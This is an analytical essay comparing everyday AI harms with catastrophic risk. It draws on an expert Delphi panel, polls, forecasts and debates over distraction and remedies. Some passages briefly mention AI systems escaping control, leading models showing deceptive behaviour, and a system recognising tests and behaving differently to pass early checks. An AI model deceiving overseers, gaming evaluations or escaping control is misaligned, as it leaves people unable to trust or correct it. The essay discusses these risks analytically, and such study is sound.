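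Cases cannot show how common a harm is, even when every fact in them is correct. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With so many vulnerable users, some will die after talking to a chatbot even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Others may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call for help, and they have no reason to sue. Eleven of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July concerned chatbots and risks of self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. That number does not show whether chatbots make such outcomes more common, less common or neither.

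A court case also cannot prove what a shared standard would have changed. The court decides whether the defendant's product injured the plaintiff, so the plaintiff's lawyers do not need to work out what would have happened if every competitor had followed the same rule. Regulators could get closer to an answer by having several developers introduce a new safeguard in randomly chosen regions a few months before introducing it elsewhere. If hospital admissions for self-harm then fell only in those regions, that would be evidence that the safeguard worked and of how many people it had protected.

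## What experts and the public expect

Evidence about harms in the next few years is mostly opinion, unlike the payroll records and court files that document past harms. The most detailed collection of these opinions is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks on a single scale.

### How the panel worked

The experts answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Their answers were anonymous, and they could revise them between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number who said they knew about a risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, and was 68 for competitive dynamics, the study's name for racing between developers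 or states.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was by 2030. The scale has ten columns for different kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
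| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

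### Harm below the catastrophic level

Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average weights each severity level's number by its probability. Together, these figures limit how much probability the experts can have placed on the "substantial" and "severe" levels, which make up most of the non-catastrophic range.

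A 16.6% chance of level 5 contributes 0.83 to the average, so the other 83.4% of the probability must contribute 2.66. The division that does this with the least weight on levels 3 and 4 puts about 50% on "severe" and 34% on "minor". Any other division puts more on the two levels combined. The same arithmetic gives these minimums for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Minimum for "substantial" and "severe" together | Minimum for "severe" alone |
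|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 42% | 6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 50% | 16% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 43% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 46% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 53% | 18% |

The experts considered substantial or severe harm from competitive dynamics at least three times as likely as catastrophe. For false information, they considered it at least four times as likely. The averages for the five risks lie within 0.05 of one another, so their order means very little.

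"Substantial" harm starts at a single death or a loss of $1 million, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they seem that racing will harm whole societies. One expert noted that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lose a year's work, the damage is already above the lower limit, even if everyone else enjoys cheap digital art. Another gave no points to minor harm from competitive dynamics because people had already died by suicide after talking to chatbots, and considered competition for users a major factor. Neither example involves a large part of a population. The "severe" column is a better guide to societal-scale harm, and its minimum for competitive dynamics is 16%.

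The rating also combines two beliefs that an expert must hold to expect severe harm from racing: that developers will take less care, and that people will suffer as a result.

### What mitigations might change

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from 16.6% to 7%. It remains at 11% for inequality and unemployment, 11% for power centralisation, and 12% for environmental harm. This suggests that safety measures can restrain competition but can't do much about jobs, concentrated power or environmental harm.

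MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* leans towards this reading. It suggests that market concentration and the replacement of human labour may be hard to address with model guardrails alone, and may also call for competition policy and labour protections. One expert assumed that pragmatic mitigations would "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust cases would move too slowly to matter within five years. This fits the earlier distinction between harms from careless products and harms from speed.

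The numbers support this reading less well. The chance of catastrophe from power centralisation falls from 18% to 11%, a cut of about two-fifths. The chance from dangerous capabilities, the most technical of the leading risks, falls by only a slightly larger proportion, from 21.5% to 12%. Both risks stay above 10%, as do weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics is the unusual case, because the chance falls by more than half.

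Mitigations lowered average severity, which also reflects the smaller harms, by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The experts evidently thought that affordable measures would help with unemployment and pollution about as much as with most other risks, at least on this scale.

The scenario also does not isolate safety measures on AI models. "Cost-effective efforts" by governments could include retraining programmes, taxes or clean power stations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts probably imagined different policies. Differences between the risk ratings may also partly reflect who rated each risk. Only 34 experts had relevant knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 68 for racing, so at least half of the racing group cannot have rated both.

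The experts thought racing was highly controllable, even though restraint is unstable in many models of rivalry. One expert thought that "only a little bit of coordination" would be enough within an industry. Developers could set up a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. The same expert was less sure about races between countries. Another expected firms to release models they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. If the first expert is right, a shared standard would be effective and need little coordination, but the study did not cover which mitigations would work.

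### Problems with the estimates

The panelists chose to spend their time on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The rest of the panel joined through an open sign-up form and professional networks. People who accept such an invitation may be more worried than those who ignore it, and each panelist rated the risks closest to their own work. Only nine panelists worked for a frontier AI company.

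A larger problem is that economic harm can reach the top of the scale without killing anyone. If a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion, and one expert complained that this would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. Experts commenting on fraud and cyberattacks mentioned a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion spread over five years, and said both harms had already reached it in 2025. The published average combines answers from experts who reason this way, and so report a present cost, with answers from experts who picture a million deaths, and so forecast something unprecedented.

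The columns are also badly matched. Election interference with widespread misinformation counts as "minor", as does a loss of $10,000. Data centres added $9.3 billion to one year's bill in the PJM electricity auction, which would count as "severe", the same level as an authoritarian takeover and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Financial harms will therefore tend to score higher than damage to institutions.

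According to MIT FutureTech, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it by the one that reached the highest level. A risk that could be catastrophic in ten ways can therefore score high even if each is unlikely. As an invented example, if each of ten kinds of harm had an independent 2% chance of reaching level 5, the chance of at least one reaching it would be 18%, about what the experts gave for the leading risks. Real harms are not independent, so the rule's actual effect would be smaller.

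The scale also leaves out benefits and alternatives, and has no way to subtract harm that would have happened anyway. One expert asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or a comparison with a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function. The estimate works less well for some groups of patients and may keep them from getting transplants, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get.

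The answers also seem to reflect the question format. Even with mitigations, they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk, including risks such as toxic content, for which one expert wrote that catastrophe was unlikely. People who must spread 100 points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave a box nearly empty. They may also lower their second answer because the question mentions mitigations. One participant wondered how much of the shift came from people preferring round numbers like 5 and 10.

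It would be a mistake to add the risks together, because the same disaster could appear under racing, dangerous capabilities and weapons. With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

### Other experts and forecasters

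In the forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's estimate for racing alone, 16.6%, is at least 47 times as high. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, which no financial loss could meet, so both sets of estimates could be right.

Some of the gap may still come from specialists' pessimism. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that specialists often give much higher chances of extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They chose specialists anyway, because few generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard by which a forecast of 2% would agree with an estimate of 17%. Asking both groups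 for the chance that AI kills more than a million people by 2030, with no mention of money, would show how far they differ.

AI researchers were concerned about the smaller harms before this panel was. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and more than half thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. AI has changed so much since then that their answers are now mainly of historical interest, and even the Delphi ratings are a year old.

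Experts consider more than severity when choosing the risks that concern them most. All 272 could choose up to three, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The experts may have been thinking of effects that the severity scale is poorly suited to measuring, such as a slow loss of judgement, or they may have known less about overreliance, since everyone could choose any risk.

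The panel was clearer about who would suffer, judging users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments. This split between the people harmed and those responsible is typical of an externality. One expert disagreed about jobs, comparing AI developers to makers of solar panels, who do not owe coal miners a living. On this view, the call centres that buy chatbots are responsible for protecting their workers, so a standard for developers would target the wrong firms.

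### What large companies mention

Companies rarely discuss some of these risks in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for the same 24 risks. Discrimination appeared in 41% of the companies' documents and inequality or unemployment in 3%. None of the 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralisation.

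Managers may still have thought about racing. A company that admitted in its annual report to releasing unsafe products to beat a rival would give evidence to anyone who later sued it. Companies also tend to report what threatens their own finances, and much of the harm from a race falls on others. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it, and Anthropic does name competition as a danger in its safety policy.

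### Public opinion

Most US adults (64%), including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, and 8% think it is developing too slowly, according to an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each, so that finding does not depend on one pollster's wording.

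Polls like these measure public concern rather than the level of risk. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of layoffs, deepfakes, human extinction or poor customer service chatbots. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure cannot be converted into a probability, because a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction. It also concerns a far larger harm than most of those discussed here.

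*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. People in many of these countries use the same products, so differences in product safety are unlikely to be the main reason. Economic prospects, news coverage and trust in government could all matter, so greater nervousness in a country does not necessarily mean AI has done more damage there.

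The polls are more useful for judging whether voters would support a shared standard than for measuring harm. A bipartisan majority that thinks AI is developing too fast makes a standard easier to pass, but respondents can say this without giving anything up. Pollsters could instead ask whether people would accept a year's delay in new medical or office tools in return for more testing. To learn about harm, they could ask about people's experiences, such as whether a scammer using a cloned voice has cheated them out of money in the past year, although many victims would not know that the voice was cloned.

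## How these harms compare with catastrophic risk

The Delphi experts put smaller harms and catastrophes on a single scale, but the two kinds of risk differ in size and also in who loses, whether people can notice and repair the damage, what evidence researchers can collect and which remedies might work. People who agree on the facts about AI can therefore disagree about which risks governments should tackle first.

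### Five points of comparison

| | Harms below the catastrophic level | Catastrophic and existential risks |
|---|---|---|
| Size and probability | Many already happening, often of uncertain size | Enormous if they happen, with estimates of their probability far apart |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly users, workers and strangers | Almost everyone, including developers |
| Noticing and correcting | Often hard to notice, usually possible to repair | Hard to miss if sudden, perhaps impossible to repair |
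| Evidence | Payrolls, trials, court files, electricity bills | Arguments, tests for dangerous abilities, expert forecasts |
| Remedies | Liability, consumer rules, retraining, competition policy | Limits on dangerous models, security, international agreements |

Humanity can recover from some catastrophes, as it did from the Black Death and the 1918 flu pandemic, both of which Grey and Segerie count as catastrophes. Only an existential catastrophe rules out recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three forms it could take: everyone dies, civilisation collapses for good, or people survive but permanently lose control of their future. An AI-assisted attack that killed two million people would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale, but the survivors could still learn from it and write better rules.

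Developers have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin them too, but much less reason to prevent fraud against other people. Making them liable for the damage can correct this when the harm is small, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster.

Nobody has data from an AI catastrophe, so researchers study possible steps towards one, such as whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path.

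### A certain loss and an unlikely disaster

Suppose AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost people $50 billion a year for five years, or $250 billion in all. Suppose there is also a 3% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is 3% of $10 trillion, or $300 billion, which is more than the loss from fraud. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $200 billion, which is less than the loss from fraud. No forecaster can reliably tell a 2% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance.

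The ranking also depends on what one counts. In the table, the disaster costs $1 trillion a year for ten years unless it is permanent. The second row adds a million deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value US agencies place on preventing a death.

| What is counted | Fraud | Disaster, if it happens | Expected loss at 3% | Probability at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | $250 billion | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 2.5% |
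| Money and a million deaths | $250 billion | $20 trillion | $600 billion | 1.25% |
| A permanent disaster, over a century | $250 billion | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 0.25% |
| A permanent disaster and permanent fraud, over a century | $5 trillion | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 5% |

Deaths and irreversibility are both reasons to prioritise the disaster. But the fraud ranks first again in the last row, because nobody stops it after five years. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends partly on the assumption that society will fix its smaller problems.

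Knowing which risk is larger is not enough to decide where to spend money. If a $1 billion programme could reduce the fraud by a tenth, it would save $25 billion. If the same money could instead reduce the chance of disaster from 3% to 2.9%, it would save an expected $10 billion. The fraud programme would be the better use of the money, even though the disaster is the larger risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to base them on. The forecasts in the previous section ranged from 0.01% to 16.6%, though for differently defined catastrophes. Over that range, the expected cost of a $10 trillion disaster goes from $1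 billion to about $1.7 trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish uncertainty that more evidence can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. More observation is unlikely to settle the chance of a nuclear war. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the asteroid because the true risk may be zero, and research might establish that.

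But governments have to choose before the research is finished, and doing nothing about a possible disaster also assumes something about its probability. The equal-risk column is more useful to them than a point estimate because an official who cannot say whether the chance is 1% or 10% may still be confident that it is above 0.25%.

### Putting catastrophe first

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make an early case for concentrating on the worst outcomes. They list four sources of danger: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and "rogue" systems that escape control. AI could not yet do everything they feared, but their main argument was that it might be too late to act once it could.

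In a 2022 experiment, researchers took a system that designed non-toxic medicines and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a molecule is only one step towards an attack, but one successful group could be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a single successful fraudster does limited damage. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts is therefore much more reassuring for fraud than for engineered plagues.

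In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to rivalry between the United States and China. A country that races may lose, provoke a war, or create something that nobody can control. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could prevent a race by holding back, rather than lose one. This is the same first step as in the argument about haste, except that the competitors are states instead of companies and the resulting harm is much larger.

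Sienicki and Sienicki set out what such arguments must establish. In their illustrative path, a hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely and overcome attempts to intervene, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe from which it cannot recover. If the path has six steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of completing the path is 1.6%. At 80% per step, it is 26%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce large disagreements about the total. Several separate paths would also add to the risk, so doubts about one do not rule out the others.

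Philosophers also dispute particular steps in the argument for catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the claim that advanced AI systems would seek power over people because power is useful for almost any goal. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a system would have to overcome many physical limits before it could "go rogue", and that work on present problems would give researchers chances to intervene. This is reassuring only if dangerous systems show their faults early, because a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early checks.

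Researchers can give priority to catastrophe and still take other harms seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that competing companies may automate work in ways that lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI. The disagreement is partly about whether these harms are separate problems or stages on the way to catastrophe.

### Small harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues against treating social harms and existential risks as separate. A "decisive" existential risk involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An "accumulative" one builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse.

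Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. A cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response.

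A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. In the model, AI does some new damage to institutions every year, and society repairs a share of the total each year. That share is about half when the total is small, and it falls by half a percentage point for every unit of damage that has built up.

| New damage per year | Level at which the total settles | Sudden extra damage that would make it grow without limit |
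|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 20 units | More than 60 units |
| 12 units | 40 units | More than 20 units |
| 13 units | It never settles | None needed |

If yearly damage rises by half, from 8 units to 12, society can absorb a shock only a third as large. This happens only because damage weakens society's ability to repair itself. If people always repaired half the accumulated damage each year, the total would settle at 24 units with 12 added a year, and society would eventually recover from a shock of any size.

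In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly objects that this literature includes feedback that makes the harm worse but leaves out the conflict, protest and changes of opinion that could stop it. Several episodes support this objection. State prosecutors sued over chatbots, China and California wrote rules for artificial companions, and a computer science conference changed its submission rules before the surge in papers.

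Slow harms may provoke less resistance than sudden ones. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons: there may be no dramatic event, AI's influence is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life, and a change over months is harder to measure than one bad answer. They imagine a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Together, the replies make the user steadily more suspicious, but a test that checks them one at a time would miss this because each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule.

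Li and colleagues do not claim that these harms are worse than existential threats, or that repeated AI use is generally harmful. They use social media research to identify mechanisms to look for, but warn against assuming that chatbots have the same effects.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to existential catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army and civil service. If AI filled these roles better than people do, firms and governments could prosper while giving less weight to what people want.

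People might remain rich for a while and lose only their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. As in the speed route, the products could pass every safety test, but here a slower pace would not necessarily change the outcome.

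Governments could tax AI and share the revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their income. A government has less reason to listen to citizens it supports than to taxpayers it depends on. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might also fall behind countries that did not.

These are mechanisms, not forecasts. So far the labour data offer little sign that economies can do without people, since total employment in the American payrolls grew. A long fall in labour's share of income would be better evidence for gradual disempowerment, especially if governments also became less responsive to voters. Kasirzadeh's case is weak on whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations' collapses did not end humanity by pointing to Covid-19, which disrupted economies worldwide.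 Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

### A technology that societies can adapt to

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because firms have to build products and reorganise work around it. They think its harms could still be large. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, concentrated power and the decline of the free press matter far more than losing control of a superintelligence. They compare these harms to the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

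They doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get much power, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. An organisation would not give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but treat deception as an engineering problem that researchers can detect and fix, partly using AI. If a system could recognise a test and behave differently in it, its record on minor tasks would be much less informative.

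Parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also challenge the case against haste. A model usually can't distinguish an advertiser's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they expect spam filters and browser warnings to prevent more fraud than the model's refusals. If they are right, a developer that skimps on those refusals does less harm than the second step suggests. They also see no obvious reason for countries to race to the bottom on accidents, since a country with weak rules suffers most of its own accidents. Nuclear power saw no race comparable to the one for nuclear weapons. This reasoning does not cover cyberattacks on other countries, which they treat separately, or a system that escapes control and does damage abroad.

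*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Some effects have also been quick, such as the doubling of submissions to a computer science conference within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says "normal" was never meant to suggest that adapting would be easy.

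They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, rather than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The British security agency's account of the autumn 2026 cyberattacks partly supports them. According to the agency, good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it saw, but many victims had not followed it.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies to spend money and cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Their position therefore depends on governments getting better at building resilience,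 which by their own account the American government does badly.

### The dispute over distraction

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have made the same complaint. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it as the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future, all at the expense of people whom AI is already harming.

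Swoboda and colleagues find these links poorly supported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with no stake in the industry. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the criticism is still sound. However, the lack of evidence for these links does not rule them out.

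Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

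The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The earlier capability results come from the first experiment, and the earlier impact and likelihood results come from the second.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, could be chance |
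| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, could be chance | Up 0.07, could be chance |

The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and its p-value was 0.051 after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Judging from the published p-value, its margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect on Americans' ratings is unlikely. Across all groups in that experiment, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

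These ratings are a weak test of the distraction idea. Participants could give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas a government with a limited budget has to trade one off against the other. The survey also asked everyone about immediate harms, but a real distraction might work by keeping people from thinking about them at all. Participants saw only five headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. A stronger test would ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm.

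The experiments don't show whether talk of catastrophe affects budgets, laws or researchers' choice of topics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. This reduced funding for work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have spent some of the money on that work.

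Evidence from lawmaking is mixed. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by US state committees on AI and found that 44% discussed misinformation, while none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Legislators were evidently considering present harms at that stage. But the California and New York laws on the most powerful models deal almost entirely with catastrophe. Researchers could learn more by studying which bills legislators dropped to make time for others, and why.

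Some harms may get little attention for reasons unrelated to concern about catastrophic risk. *Brainrot* (2026), on lost skills and addiction to AI, suggests that companies concentrate on risks that are easy to identify, affect their profits and are covered by existing regulations. A slow loss of skill would fit all three criteria poorly.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not kept the public engaged, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign for a shared standard might therefore win more support by describing harms in these areas, even if its organisers mainly feared a catastrophe.

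### Remedies that help with both, and remedies that conflict

Some measures reduce both kinds of risk at little cost to either. Others help with one and make the other worse.

| Remedy | Effect on smaller harms | Effect on catastrophic risks | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Reveal faults, if the rules cover small repeated harms | Give early warning of dangerous behaviour | Little |
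| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Fewer break-ins | Attacks spread less easily | Cost |
| Slower development by everyone | More time to adjust | More time for safety research | Later benefits |
| Retraining and income support | Help displaced workers | Little direct effect | Possible dependence on the state |
| Limits on open-weight models | Fewer tools for criminals, but more market concentration | Fewer people with dangerous abilities | Safety against competition |
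| Models that examine users' data for signs of misuse | May stop some fraud, but reduce privacy | May stop some attacks | Safety against privacy |

Priorities conflict most sharply over open-weight models. People worried about engineered plagues want few people to have the most capable systems, while those worried about concentrated power want access to be widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor add that depending on a few models is unsafe because one flaw then affects everybody, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also doubt that limits on access would last, since rivals can match the leading systems within months. Even a delay of a few months could be worthwhile if defenders used it to repair their systems.

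Kasirzadeh proposes dividing oversight between a central authority for the most advanced development and separate bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share warnings when problems began to combine. This would allow strict rules for the few models that could cause a catastrophe without applying them to every chatbot. Officials would still have to decide which models the strict rules should cover, and a model that seems harmless today may become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools.

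Narayanan and Kapoor suggest starting with measures that help whichever view of AI is right, such as transparency, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for independent researchers. When they wrote their later essay in 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency or audits, even though both sides of the debate supported these measures. The White House Accord has since provided for audits, but only voluntary ones.

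Incident reporting is an inexpensive first step because reporting systems already exist. If laws such as California's also covered repeated small harms, the reports would help people concerned about present victims and give those worried about harms accumulating some of the data they lack. Governments would still need surveys and payroll records to detect losses that don't involve a specific incident.
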